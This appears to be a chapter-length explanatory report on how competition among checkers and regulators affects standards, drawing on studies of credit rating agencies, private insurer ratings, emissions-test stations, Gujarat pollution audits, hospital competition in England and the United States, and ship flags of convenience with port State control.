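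Evidence from other countries suggests that dominant agencies are stricter. Hung, Kraft and colleagues (2019), in *Market Power and Credit Rating Standards*, studied corporate ratings in 27 developed markets from 1994 to 2016 and found that S&P gave lower ratings after its market share grew. After American regulators officially recognized JCR, a Japanese agency, in 2007, the big global agencies lost market share in Japan, and their ratings of Japanese companies became more generous relative to their ratings elsewhere in the region.

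Stricter ratings are not always more accurate, though. Hung and colleagues found that, after adjusting for companies' finances, the average American company's rating fell 2.6 notches between 1994 and 2016, although defaults did not increase. Some of the loosening in Japan may have corrected excessive caution.

Not every new competitor leads to looser ratings. Vu and colleagues studied the ratings of 132 national governments from 2000 to 2016. When Fitch's share in a region rose by one standard deviation, Moody's ratings there rose by an average of 1.6 notches and S&P's by 1. But when DBRS, a smaller agency with more generous ratings, gained share, Moody's and S&P became stricter. Vu and colleagues think the two agencies were trying to make DBRS look unreliable. The link between competition and ratings weakened after Europe and the United States began tightening their regulation of rating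 agencies in 2010.

The evidence for inflation is stronger for structured securities, which pool many loans and divide the payments into layers with different risks. Vu and colleagues review one study that found Moody's and S&P inflated these ratings to fend off Fitch, and another that found the large agencies and DBRS loosened their standards to attract business. Issuers can also shop for ratings more easily in this market. An agency can rate a company from its public accounts without being hired, but the issuer of a structured security can withhold the information an agency needs.

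### Mortgage securities before 2008

In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, banks pooled thousands of home loans at a time and divided each pool into layers, designed so that as many as possible would earn a AAA rating. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, reported in 2011 that Moody's had given AAA ratings to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities from 2000 to 2007. Of the mortgage securities that got this rating in 2006, 83% later lost it.

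Investigators found direct evidence that agencies considered their market share when they set standards. A Senate subcommittee published a 2004 email in which an S&P employee proposed discussing changes to the rating criteria "because of the ongoing threat of losing deals". In a $1.375 billion settlement in 2015, S&P admitted that concern for its relationships with issuers had influenced when it tested and released updates to one of its rating models. A 2007 presentation to Moody's directors included the complaint that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends", since issuers and many investors wanted high ratings.

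The commission blamed the drive for market share and pressure from the banks that paid for ratings, but it also blamed flawed models, too few staff and weak government oversight. The models relied on data from decades in which house prices had not fallen sharply across the whole country. An agency with no competitors could have made that mistake too, though it would have risked less business by correcting it.

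### Private ratings for life insurers

Earlier studies found that ratings bought by investors were stricter, but making investors pay again may not be a reliable remedy, because investors can also want a generous rating. American life insurers, for example, increasingly hold bonds with private letter ratings, which an agency discloses only to whoever pays for them. Regulators use these ratings, like public ones, to decide how much capital an insurer must hold, so an insurer can save money if the agency understates the risk.

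In *Market Knows Best*, Drexler and Polacek (2026) of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago report that life insurers' holdings of these bonds grew tenfold, to $478 billion in 2025. Insurers say they use private ratings to protect confidential information. But Drexler and Polacek found that their use grew most at the insurers with the most to lose from a planned change in capital rules that was unrelated to confidentiality.

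They also found that privately rated bonds yielded 1.26 percentage points more than comparable publicly rated bonds, as if they were about three notches riskier. Part of the extra yield compensates investors for holding bonds that are hard to sell, a risk that ratings aren't supposed to measure, so defaults are a better test of rating inflation. From 2020 to 2025, privately rated bonds were 0.5 percentage points more likely to default than publicly rated bonds with the same grade, a gap of about one notch. Among investment-grade bonds, the gap was 1.3 points, or about three notches.

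A Columbia Business School study by Li, Oh and Ricciardi similarly estimated a gap of two to three notches. It found that a private BBB carried roughly the same risk of loss as a public BB+ or BB, The Royal Gazette reported, so some bonds rated investment grade would not have been with a public rating. KBRA, which issues many private ratings, replied that the study's main conclusions depended on assumptions that went beyond the data, according to Private Equity Wire. KBRA has a commercial interest in the answer, but losses were below 1% and the years were fairly good for borrowers, so a recession would be a better test.

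State insurance regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which has its own office for assessing bonds. The DESK's *Rules & Ratings* describes an NAIC report on 109 securities that had moved to private ratings. The private ratings averaged 2.74 notches higher than the office's own. The gap was 3.01 notches for smaller agencies and 1.9 for larger ones. The typical gap is probably smaller, because an insurer has most reason to seek a private rating when the official one is low. The NAIC later withdrew the report, though CeFPro's *Private credit risks spark clash between regulators and insurers* (2026) says it still shapes the debate.

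The smaller agencies have also won most of the new business. According to International Monetary Fund figures cited by Institutional Investor, the three largest agencies rated about 1,000 private securities in both 2019 and 2023, while the number rated by specialized agencies rose from roughly 2,000 to about 7,000. This is consistent with insurers choosing the more generous agencies, but specialized agencies may also be quicker or know these loans better.

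In August 2024 the NAIC voted to let its office challenge ratings it considers unreasonable. The power was due to take effect in January 2026, but KBRA's *Private Credit* notes that the NAIC delayed it. Claims Journal's *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren* (2026) reports that in September the NAIC cited this power when it told Senator Elizabeth Warren that state supervision was keeping up with the market. The same week Marc Rowan, chief executive of the investment firm Apollo, warned that states may be tempted to loosen their rules to attract insurers, much as ship registries compete for owners.

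### Emissions tests in New York

Drivers in New York State must have their cars' emissions tested, usually at a private garage, gas station or dealer of their choice. The state fixes the fee, which was about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere when Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied the market (*Customer-Driven Misconduct*, 2013). Stations can earn much more from service and repairs. A 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee needed about $2,200 of this work a year, and garages typically keep half of such bills after direct costs. A station that failed one could therefore lose about $1,100 a year if the owner went elsewhere.

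The station connects its equipment to the car's computer, which stores a code when it detects a fault. A dishonest mechanic can erase the code just before the test. The computer then has to repeat its internal checks, which takes many miles of driving. But the state lets a car pass with one check unfinished, or two if the car is from 2000 or earlier.

Bennett and colleagues analyzed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. They counted each station's rivals within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, and adjusted for the car's model, age, mileage and neighborhood. Each additional rival raised the share of cars that passed by about 0.09 percentage points. About 7% of cars failed, so roughly one failure in 80 became a pass. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the next year, and stations with more rivals were more likely to lose them.

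Several comparisons suggest that competition caused the leniency. Police departments, universities and utilities run stations that test only their own vehicles, and these stations did not pass more cars when more stations were nearby. At other stations, the effect was larger for older cars, whose results are easier to fake, and very small for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch stations.

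The fixed fee pushed stations toward leniency because they could not compete on price. A station could not charge $20 to undercut a neighbor charging $27. It could offer shorter waits, much as airlines under price control offered more flights, but a driver whose warning light is on mostly wants to pass. New stations had no regular customers and could not attract them with an introductory discount. Nearby rivals increased leniency more at new stations than at established ones.

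The measured effect of having rivals within two blocks is small compared with the total amount of cheating. Earlier studies, mostly of an older tailpipe test, estimated that stations fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed. But a station with no rival within two blocks may still have a competitor half a mile away, so Bennett and colleagues did not measure how honest a station would be with no competition at all.

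### Changing who chooses and pays the checker

Letting inspectors set their own prices would not necessarily make them stricter. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit yearly reports by private auditors. The factories chose and paid the auditors, who competed on price. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, although a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Auditors had apparently been skipping measurements and reporting what their clients wanted. Other engineers measured the same pollutants soon afterward and found that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory meeting the legal limit.

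Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year trial at 473 factories. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- They sent engineers to repeat a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, they paid the more accurate auditors up to 52,500 rupees and the least accurate 35,000.

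Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest people. The factories also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. Honest reports might have achieved much less if the regulator had ignored them.

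The trial tested all the changes as a package, so anyone copying it for bond ratings or audits of AI developers can't be sure which parts are safe to leave out. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, a factory could bribe its assigned auditor. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in work even for an auditor who sometimes failed a recheck.

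In May 2010 the US Senate voted for a similar system for credit ratings, in which a board would assign an agency to each new structured security. The final law told the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the agencies, to study the idea first, and the commission never adopted it. One difficulty is that ratings are much harder to recheck than pollution readings. In Gujarat, engineers typically returned about ten days after the auditor, but a bond may take years to default, and even then a single default does not prove the rating was wrong. A board could still compare each agency's record over thousands of bonds, but by the time it had enough defaults to judge, investors would already have lost money.

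## Fixed prices and negotiated prices: hospitals

A fixed fee pushed New York's emissions testers toward leniency because drivers wanted their cars to pass. Hospital patients want treatment that works, so hospitals that cannot undercut one another may try to attract patients with better care.

Hospitals provide the closest thing to a test of how price rules change the effects of competition, because governments changed the rules while hospitals kept treating the same illnesses. In England's tax-funded National Health Service (NHS), hospitals negotiated prices with local health authorities in the 1990s and received fixed national prices in the 2000s. In the United States, Medicare pays a fixed price for each diagnosis, while private insurers negotiate prices with the same hospitals.

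Deaths in hospital are also common enough to measure. Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues (2011), in *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?*, used data on 433,325 English heart-attack patients from 2002 to 2008. Each hospital site averaged about 270 of these patients a year, of whom about 38 died within 30 days, whereas the airline in the earlier example would expect one fatal crash a decade.

### How the price rule changes the incentive

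Suppose a hospital chooses both its price and its quality. Gaynor (2006), in *What Do We Know About Competition and Quality in Health Care Markets?*, adapts a formula from the economics of advertising to show how much a profit-seeking hospital will spend on quality:

*k* / *p* = *a* / *b*

Here *k* is spending on quality per patient and *p* is the price. The hospital gains *a*% more patients if it raises quality by 1%, and loses *b*% of its patients if it raises its price by 1%. If patients barely react to price (a small *b*), the hospital can charge well above cost. Each extra patient then brings in more profit, so the hospital has more reason to attract patients with better care.

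For example, suppose basic care costs £3,000 per patient, with *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 2. The hospital charges £10,000 and spends 0.4/2 = 20% of that, or £2,000, on quality. If insurers bargain harder and *b* doubles to 4, the price falls to about £4,600 and quality spending falls to 10% of the price, or about £460.

More rivals usually raise both *a* and *b*, because patients and insurers can go elsewhere more easily. In theory, competition can therefore either raise or lower quality when hospitals negotiate prices. But buyers can often compare prices more easily than death rates, and then *b* rises more and quality falls. Gaynor adds that some of this loss may be acceptable, since a hospital sheltered from price competition can spend more on quality than it is worth to patients.

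When prices are fixed, hospitals compete on quality. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients and earns a margin of £1,000 on each. If it spends £100 more per patient on quality, its margin falls to £900, and it needs at least 112 more patients to earn as much as before. That number depends heavily on the original margin. The hospital is more likely to attract the extra patients if several rivals are nearby, because it can draw patients away from those rivals.

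| Margin per patient before the extra spending | Extra patients needed to recover £100 per patient |
|---|---|
| £1,000 | 112 |
| £500 | 250 |
| £200 | 1,000 |
| £100 or less | No number is enough |

If the fixed price is below the cost of treating one more patient, the hospital loses money on each new patient. It then has a financial reason to make itself less attractive, and rivals make this easier because dissatisfied patients can go elsewhere.

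### Heart attacks under fixed prices

Comparing hospitals by market share can be misleading, since a hospital may have a large share because it is good. Kessler and McClellan (1999), in *Is Hospital Competition Socially Wasteful?*, avoided this problem by predicting patients' choice of hospital mainly from how far they lived from each one. They used the predictions to measure competition for nearly all elderly Medicare patients outside rural areas who had a new heart attack between 1985 and 1994.

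Patients in the least competitive quarter of markets had a death rate about 1.5 percentage points higher than patients in the most competitive areas, according to NBER's *Hospital Competition Improves Quality and Lowers Cost*. Kessler and McClellan also measured spending, because hospitals might compete by adding services that do patients little good. They found that competition's overall effect was ambiguous in the 1980s but clearly beneficial in the 1990s.

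Part of the change came from the growth of managed-care plans, private insurers that limit their members to certain hospitals and bargain over prices. Medicare patients used the same hospitals as these plans' members, so the American result doesn't isolate the effect of fixed prices.

The change in England was more sudden. From January 2006, NHS patients who needed a planned operation could choose among at least four hospitals, and the hospital they chose received a fixed national price. Cooper and colleagues reasoned that this choice would matter little in areas with only one hospital within reach, so they compared trends in heart-attack deaths between areas with more and less competition.

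Before mid-2006, death rates followed similar trends in areas with more and less competition. Afterward, the death rate fell 0.31 percentage points a year faster in areas where competition was one standard deviation higher. That is a large difference, since the national rate fell by about 0.6 points a year, from 15.6% in 2002 to 12.0% in 2008.

Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper reached a similar conclusion by comparing about 130 NHS hospital organizations in 2003 and 2007. *Hospital quality competition under fixed prices* (Gravelle, Santos and colleagues, 2012) reports that heart-attack deaths fell 2.9% less at hospitals in markets that were 10% more concentrated, meaning fewer hospitals shared the patients. Deaths from all causes showed a weaker version of the same pattern. The difference disappeared when the researchers used actual market shares instead of predicted ones, possibly because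 good hospitals gain patients and so appear to face less competition.

### The NHS when hospitals negotiated prices

The NHS's earlier experiment, the internal market of the 1990s, had the opposite result. Hospitals competed on price and quality for bulk contracts from local health authorities. Propper, Burgess and Green studied 202 hospital organizations in the mid-1990s and found that 10% more rivals per head of population was associated with a heart-attack death rate about 1.9% higher.

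Propper, Burgess and Gossage followed 145 hospital organizations from 1991 to 2000. They compared the years when the government encouraged competition with the years when it did not, because hospitals with many rivals might have served sicker cities. When competition was encouraged, heart-attack deaths fell more slowly at hospitals with more rivals, but waiting times fell. Health authorities could easily see prices and waiting times but not death rates, so hospitals had reason to move money from emergency care to shortening their queues.

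The 1990s and the 2000s differed in more than their price rules. In 2006, patients and their family doctors chose the hospital, and the government soon launched a website that now shows death and infection rates. Better information would strengthen the response to quality (*a* in Gaynor's formula) even if hospitals still negotiated their prices. Cooper and colleagues also note that nearly all researchers agree the internal market never gave hospitals strong financial incentives, which makes it a weak test of negotiated prices.

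American hospitals face both price rules at once, since Medicare fixes its prices and managed-care plans negotiate theirs. Gowrisankaran and Town found that in California, competition for Medicare patients was associated with more deaths from heart attacks and pneumonia, while competition for managed-care patients was associated with fewer, the reverse of the English pattern. They argued that Medicare paid California hospitals too little for heart-attack care. Shen found that cuts in Medicare's prices raised deaths, particularly in competitive markets. Both findings fit the table above, where a fixed price encourages quality only if it leaves a large enough margin.

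### What heart-attack deaths can measure

Most of these studies count heart-attack deaths, although heart-attack patients rarely choose their hospital. *Hospital Competition, Quality, and Expenditures in the U.S. Medicare Population* (Colla, Bynum and colleagues, 2016) points out that ambulances usually go to the nearest emergency room or to the hospital they work with, because treatment works best within 90 minutes. So a hospital that improves its heart-attack care will gain few heart-attack patients.

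If healthier patients sought out better hospitals, those hospitals' results would overstate the quality of their care. Cooper and colleagues chose to study heart attacks partly to avoid this problem. They expected competition for planned operations to improve management throughout a hospital, including its emergency care.

Gravelle and colleagues describe some support for this idea from Bloom and colleagues, who interviewed managers and clinicians at 100 NHS hospital organizations. Governments avoid closing hospitals in closely contested constituencies, so some areas have more hospitals for political reasons that have little to do with quality. Bloom and colleagues used these differences to estimate that having three more rivals improved a hospital's management score by more than one standard deviation, which they estimated would mean 6% fewer heart-attack deaths.

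Hospitals that do well on one measure often do no better on others, which suggests that good management does not improve everything at once. Gravelle and colleagues compared 16 measures at 147 NHS hospital organizations and found that most were barely related. For example, hospitals with more stroke deaths did not have noticeably more stroke readmissions (a correlation of 0.04, where 1 would be a perfect match). In American hospitals, Colla and colleagues found essentially no correlation between heart-attack deaths and complications after hip or knee replacement.

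Chance explains some of these low correlations. The average hospital in Colla and colleagues' data replaced the hips of 44 Medicare patients in two years, and 9.7% of such patients had complications, or about four per hospital. One or two more or fewer complications could therefore change a hospital's ranking. Still, the correlations are too low to safely treat heart-attack deaths as a measure of a whole hospital's quality.

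The English heart-attack result also depends on how researchers adjust for the type of heart attack. In *Heterogeneous effects of patient choice and hospital competition on mortality*, Moscelli, Gravelle and colleagues (2018) used data up to 2010, adjusted more finely for diagnosis, and found no statistically significant effect of the 2006 reform on heart-attack or stroke deaths. Deaths after hip fractures fell by 0.62 percentage points, from an average of 3.5%, although the margin of error extended almost to zero.

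### Hip and knee replacements

Planned operations are a more direct test because hospitals compete for the patients who need them. *Hospital competition and quality for non-emergency patients in the English NHS* (Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani, 2020) examines hip replacements, knee replacements and heart bypass surgery from 2002 to 2011. It measures quality by how many patients returned to hospital as emergencies within 28 days.

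After 2006, hospitals with more rivals got worse at replacing hips and knees. At a hospital with the average number of rivals, emergency readmissions rose by 0.57 percentage points after hip replacements (from about 5.7%) and by 0.30 points after knee replacements (from less than 2%), compared with a hospital that had no rivals. Patients at hospitals with more rivals also waited longer for these operations and went home sooner. Bypass surgery showed no effect.

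This was probably because the fixed price was too low. The NHS based each price on hospitals' average costs in the previous two years, so prices lagged when costs rose. Moscelli and colleagues estimate that in 2009–2011 hospitals lost an average of £750 per knee replacement, £485 per hip replacement and £370 per bypass. Public hospitals may accept such losses because their staff want to treat people. But when patients became freer to choose their hospital, those with good care and short waits attracted more patients whose treatment lost them money.

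These estimates are rough. Average cost includes overheads that don't rise with one more patient, so a hospital can lose money on an operation on average and still gain financially from doing another. Moscelli and colleagues assume that hospitals were full enough for an extra patient to cost more than the average. Bypasses lost only £115 less than hip replacements, a small gap to explain why hip replacements got worse and bypasses did not. Only 47 hospital sites performed bypasses, so a modest decline would also have been harder to detect.

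Another possibility is that hospitals shifted effort toward emergency care. If patients judged hospitals by their death rates, a hospital could attract patients by saving more emergency cases while neglecting hip replacements, which very few people die from. This fits the fall in deaths after hip fractures, which are often treated by the same departments as hip replacements.

Even a generous price may give a hospital little reason to improve. Moscelli and colleagues cite evidence that when a hospital's quality improves by 10%, demand for its hip replacements and bypasses rises by only about 1%. The hospital in the earlier example would gain ten patients, worth £10,000, so the improvement would be profitable only if it cost less than about £10 per patient. Financial gain alone therefore seems too weak to explain a large fall in heart-attack deaths. Managers also had their careers to consider,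 since the government had removed senior managers at some poorly performing hospitals and given successful hospitals more independence.

Patients can benefit from choice even if no hospital improves. Gaynor, Propper and Seiler found that the 2006 reform reduced deaths among bypass patients because more of them went to better hospitals. Moscelli and colleagues measured how care changed at each hospital, so both results can be right.

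Colla and colleagues tested the theory on four groups of American Medicare patients in 2010 and 2011. Medicare paid the same price whichever nearby hospital a patient used, but treatments differed in profitability and in how freely patients could choose a hospital. The table shows the change in outcomes when competition was two standard deviations higher.

| Patients | Profit and choice | What went with more competition |
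|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | Profitable, little choice | Deaths 0.67 points lower (average 14.8%) in the simplest comparison, but no clear difference in the most careful one |
| Hip and knee replacement | Profitable, free choice | Almost no difference in complications |
| Advanced dementia | Probably unprofitable, little choice | Feeding tubes 1.4 points more common (average 6.2%) |

Doctors regard feeding tubes as poor care for people dying of dementia, so this result fits the prediction that competition worsens unprofitable care. Colla and colleagues suspected that hospitals in competitive markets had more reason to avoid these patients. But the study compared different hospitals at a single point in time, and the ones in competitive markets may have differed in other ways.

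The evidence on hip and knee replacements contradicts the theory, or at least shows that it needs another condition. Patients had weeks to choose and hospitals earned good margins, so competition should have improved care most there. However, the public had no data on complication rates, and many patients rely on doctors who tend to refer them to affiliated hospitals. A hospital that prevented more complications might therefore have attracted few additional patients.

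So a fixed price can lead hospitals to compete by improving care only if the price covers the cost of treating extra patients well, and if patients or their doctors can recognize better care and act on it. For hip replacements, the first condition probably wasn't met in England, and the second probably wasn't met in the United States.

### Newer studies and mergers

Most European evidence since then has favored competition. *The Impact of Hospital Competition on the Quality of Care in Europe*, a 2024 review, found that eight of 14 studies linked competition to better care and one linked it to worse care. The other five found mixed results or no link. Outside Europe, *Heterogeneous effects of hospital competition on inpatient quality* (2024) examined five diseases in Sichuan, China. Competition made no clear difference for most of them, but more patients died of pneumonia and chronic lung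 disease where competition was stronger.

Mergers offer another way to study competition because they can remove a rival from a market. Gaynor reports more than 900 hospital merger deals between 1994 and 2000 in the United States, which had about 6,100 hospitals. In a 2020 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Beaulieu and colleagues compared 246 American hospitals that changed hands with 1,986 that did not. Patients rated their experience slightly worse after a takeover, but death and readmission rates did not change detectably.

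That is weak evidence about competition, because a takeover by a company with no other hospital nearby leaves the number of local rivals unchanged. Mergers can also improve care by concentrating patients, because surgeons and hospitals often get better results when they treat more cases of the same kind. In Colla and colleagues' data, hospitals that treated more heart attacks had lower death rates. A merger that weakened competition could therefore leave the death rate unchanged if the extra practice improved the remaining hospital's care enough.

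## When firms can choose their regulator: ships and flags of convenience

Shipowners, unlike English hospitals, can largely choose their regulator. Changing a ship's flag changes which country's safety, labor and pollution laws apply on board, while the ship keeps the same routes and customers.

### How a ship gets its nationality

No country governs the high seas, so international law requires every ship to have a nationality. The country that registers a ship, its flag State, has to make sure the ship is safe. Most safety standards come from treaties negotiated at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), a United Nations agency. But the IMO does not inspect ships, and each country decides which treaties to ratify and how strictly to enforce them.

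The law also requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag State, though lawyers disagree about what that means. Until recent decades, according to Vuillemey, a Greek firm's ship almost automatically flew the Greek flag. Now the firm can register the ship in Liberia for a fee, even if nobody on board is Liberian and the ship never goes there. American companies run the registries of Liberia and the Marshall Islands, two of the world's largest.

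An open registry is a ship registry that accepts foreign owners. In *15 Years of Shipping Accidents*, a review for the conservation group WWF, Butt, Johnson and colleagues object to calling all open registries flags of convenience, because the label obscures which ones fail to enforce the rules. The most widely used list of flags of convenience comes from the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), a union body that campaigns against them.

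An owner who moves to an open registry usually pays less tax and can hire a cheaper crew from any country. Some registries also require fewer crew members or overlook poor maintenance. Because only part of the saving comes from reduced safety, owners have cut safety less than the growth of open registries suggests.

A registry earns fees from each ship but bears little of the harm if one breaks up on another country's coast. It therefore has a reason to attract owners by requiring less of them, and each owner who moves adds to the pressure on the others to follow.

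Vuillemey finds that the share of the world's tonnage under flags on the ITF list rose from 30.4% to 55.1% between 1980 and 2019. The share under all open registries rose from 42.2% to 75.4%, with the steepest rise among container ships. Changes of ownership don't fully explain the growth. In a separate sample of 1,715 large ships, a given ship under a given owner was 12 to 13 percentage points more likely to fly such a flag in the 2010s than before 1990. When a ship changed flags, the new flag State had typically ratified fewer treaties than the previous one.

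Traditional maritime countries such as Norway, Denmark, France and Britain responded by setting up second registries that competed on lower taxes and more freedom for owners. This is consistent with a race to the bottom among regulators, although a country can cut taxes without weakening its safety inspections.

The clearest case of regulators competing by lowering their requirements involves ships on their way to the scrapyard. Most large ships end up on beaches in South Asia, where workers break them up in dangerous and polluting conditions. Owners in some countries face pressure to recycle ships cleanly, so many sell a ship to a middleman who reflags it for its last voyage. Vuillemey found that the share of large scrapped ships that had changed flags in their last three months rose from 4.9% in 2000 to 55.2% in 2019. Palau, which had less than 0.001% of the world's fleet, supplied 59.5%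 of those last flags in 2019.

### One company for each ship

Owners can also limit what they pay for an accident by using the one-ship companies described earlier. Suppose a group owns ten tankers worth $50 million each, and one sinks, causing $300 million of damage. If a single company owned all ten, victims could claim against the nine remaining ships, worth $450 million. If each tanker has its own company, victims can sue only the company that owned the sunken tanker, which may have nothing left except insurance.

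Shipowners have other reasons to put each ship in its own company, such as making it easier to finance or sell. But Vuillemey found that, within the same group, owners were more likely to use a separate company for larger, older and single-hulled ships, which can cause more damage or are more likely to have an accident. In the three months after inspectors detained a ship, the chance that its registered owner would change rose by 1.7 percentage points, while the chance that its ultimate owner would change rose by only 1 point. Some groups apparently responded to a detention by moving the ship to another of their own companies.

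### Did shipping become less safe?

Alderton and Winchester (2002), in *Flag states and safety*, compared flags using 3,194 accidents to cargo ships from 1997 to 1999. They divided each flag's yearly accidents by its number of ships, then averaged the three years. Flags of convenience had a worse record than national flags or second registries, but flags of convenience also varied widely. The newest and fastest-growing ones tended to be the worst, which Alderton and Winchester blamed on their being run largely for profit.

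The ITF, which had an interest in the result, sponsored the research. It is also impossible to tell from a simple accident rate whether lax flags make ships dangerous or attract ships that are already dangerous. Older ships have more accidents, and their owners have more to gain from a registry that overlooks defects. If that explains the whole difference in accident rates, closing one lax registry would mostly send its ships to another.

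Shipping became much safer while open registries grew. Butt and colleagues report that the share of the world's fleet lost at sea has fallen since 1980, according to marine insurers' records. Tanker spills of more than 700 tonnes averaged about 25 a year in the 1970s but fewer than two a year in the 2010s, according to ITOPF, a spill-response organization funded by shipowners. Over roughly the same period, the share of tanker tonnage in open registries rose from 49.1% to 71.6%.

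Shipping became safer even as open registries spread. Their spread may still have slowed the improvement, since better navigation and ship design would have reduced losses under any flag. Butt and colleagues also credit the improvement to an inspection system that does not depend on the flag State.

### How port State control works

A country cannot stop Panama from registering a badly maintained ship, but it can inspect the ship in its own ports. Under port State control, inspectors apply the main international standards to every foreign ship, including ships from countries that have not ratified the treaties. An owner who changes flags to escape a strict registry therefore still faces the same rules at a port such as Rotterdam.

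A port that was strict on its own might lose business to its neighbors, so countries coordinate their ship inspections. In 1982, four years after the tanker *Amoco Cadiz* spilled its cargo off Brittany, European countries signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU). Its active members are now Canada and 26 European countries, which share their inspection results. Similar agreements cover most of the world's other coasts, and the US Coast Guard runs its own inspection program.

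Inspectors cannot check every ship at every visit, so they choose by risk. The Paris MoU scores each ship on factors including its type, age, flag, operating company and past inspections. It inspects high-risk ships about every six months and low-risk ships every two to three years. To count as low-risk, a ship must fly a flag with a good record.

An inspector who finds a serious defect can detain the ship until the owner fixes it. In 2025 Paris MoU members made 16,474 inspections, found defects in 60% of them and detained the ship in 4.18%, according to the organization's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). They also banned 19 ships from their ports, usually after repeated detentions.

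Frequent inspection matters because a detention rarely lasts more than a few days. Suppose an owner saves $200,000 a year by putting off repairs, and each detention costs $300,000 in lost income and rushed work. If inspectors always catch the defects and inspect twice a year, detentions cost the owner $600,000 a year, more than the owner saves. If they inspect once every three years, detentions cost an average of only $100,000 a year, so putting off repairs is still profitable.

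The Paris MoU also publishes white, grey and black lists of flags, based on how often inspectors detained their ships over the past three years.

| Flag | Inspections, 2023–25 | Share ending in detention | List |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 1.3% | White |
| Malta | 3,637 | 2.8% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 5.9% | White |
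| Palau | 517 | 11.6% | Black |
| Comoros | 254 | 23.2% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 31.9% | Black |

These lists give registries a reason to compete partly on safety. A registry that lets its ships deteriorate can lose its place on the white list, and then even its well-kept ships face more frequent inspections. Owners who trade with Europe therefore have a reason to prefer a registry that keeps bad ships out. The Marshall Islands registry advertises its inspection record. In a press release that India Shipping News published as *Republic of the Marshall Islands achieves 22 Consecutive Years of QUALSHIP 21*, it pointed out that it was the only one of the three largest registries to qualify for the US Coast Guard's quality program that year.

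The safety records of the registries that were new in the 1990s have since diverged. Of those that Alderton and Winchester classed as new flags of convenience, the Cayman Islands now has the best record on the Paris white list, with no detentions in 299 inspections. Luxembourg, Gibraltar and Barbados are also on the white list, while Belize and Vanuatu are on the black list. An open registry can therefore have a very good or a very bad safety record.

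However, being on the white list does not prove that a flag has high standards. Large flags can qualify with a detention rate of up to about 6.4%, well above the regional average of about 4%, and Panama and Liberia are both above that average. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, also rates flags. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the five largest open registries had at most one potentially negative mark out of 19. But many of the marks are for tasks such as ratifying treaties and attending IMO meetings, which are easier than supervising thousands of ships.

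### Do the inspections prevent accidents?

Knapp and Franses (2007), in *Econometric analysis on the effect of port state control inspections*, found that inspections measurably affected the probability of very serious accidents, such as those that sink a ship or kill someone, but they could not measure an effect on less serious ones. The effect is hard to measure partly because inspectors choose ships they already suspect, so inspected ships could have more accidents than other ships even if every inspection made them safer.

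Knapp's thesis, *The Econometrics of Maritime Safety* (2006), analyzed about 183,000 inspections and 11,000 accidents and found that a ship's flag was only one of many useful signs of danger. The chance of detention differed between regions mainly because of the port and how its inspectors treated defects, and not necessarily because of the ships. A detention rate therefore partly measures how strict the inspectors are.

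That makes regional trends hard to interpret. The organization that coordinates inspections in Asia and the Pacific made 35,546 of them in 2025. *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025* reports its claim that a falling accident rate, which correlates strongly with the detention rate, proves its work is effective. But better ships could have lowered both rates. Around the Black Sea, IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025* gives a detention rate of 9.07%, the highest under the region's current inspection system. That could mean worse ships, stricter inspectors or both.

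The Paris MoU's detention rate has stayed above its pre-pandemic level. The organization could not trace the increase to any particular kind of defect, and it warned that standards may be slipping.

### Tankers after three famous spills

Tankers face the strictest controls, largely because of three accidents. The *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989 and spilled about 37,000 tonnes of oil. The *Erika*, a Maltese-flagged ship built in 1975, broke up off Brittany in December 1999, and the *Prestige*, a Bahamian-flagged ship built in 1976, broke up off Spain in November 2002. Malta and the Bahamas both run large open registries. But the *Exxon Valdez* was an American ship owned by one of the world's richest oil companies, so a strict registry and ample money were not enough to prevent a disaster.

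Congress responded to the Alaska spill with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which required tankers visiting American ports to have double hulls. These have two layers of steel with a space between them, so a puncture in the outer layer might not reach the oil. The act phased out existing single-hulled tankers over 25 years. It also raised the limits on what owners had to pay for spills, removed them in cases of gross negligence, and made owners prove they could pay. A double hull adds to the cost of a ship, but no company supplying the American market could save that money by choosing another flag.

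The IMO adopted a double-hull rule for new tankers in 1992. After the *Erika*, the European Union (EU) set an earlier end date for single hulls and tightened its port inspections. It also increased its supervision of classification societies, the private organizations that shipowners choose and pay to certify their ships' structures. Less than a year after the *Prestige* sank, the EU banned single-hulled tankers from carrying heavy fuel oil to or from its ports. Governments thus already had the power to impose these rules, but generally used it only after a disaster on their own coasts.

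Oil companies also inspect the tankers they hire. In 1993 they began sharing their reports, so a ship that fails one company's inspection may lose business from others. Unlike the drivers who wanted a lenient emissions test, oil companies can lose money and public goodwill if a tanker they hired spills oil.

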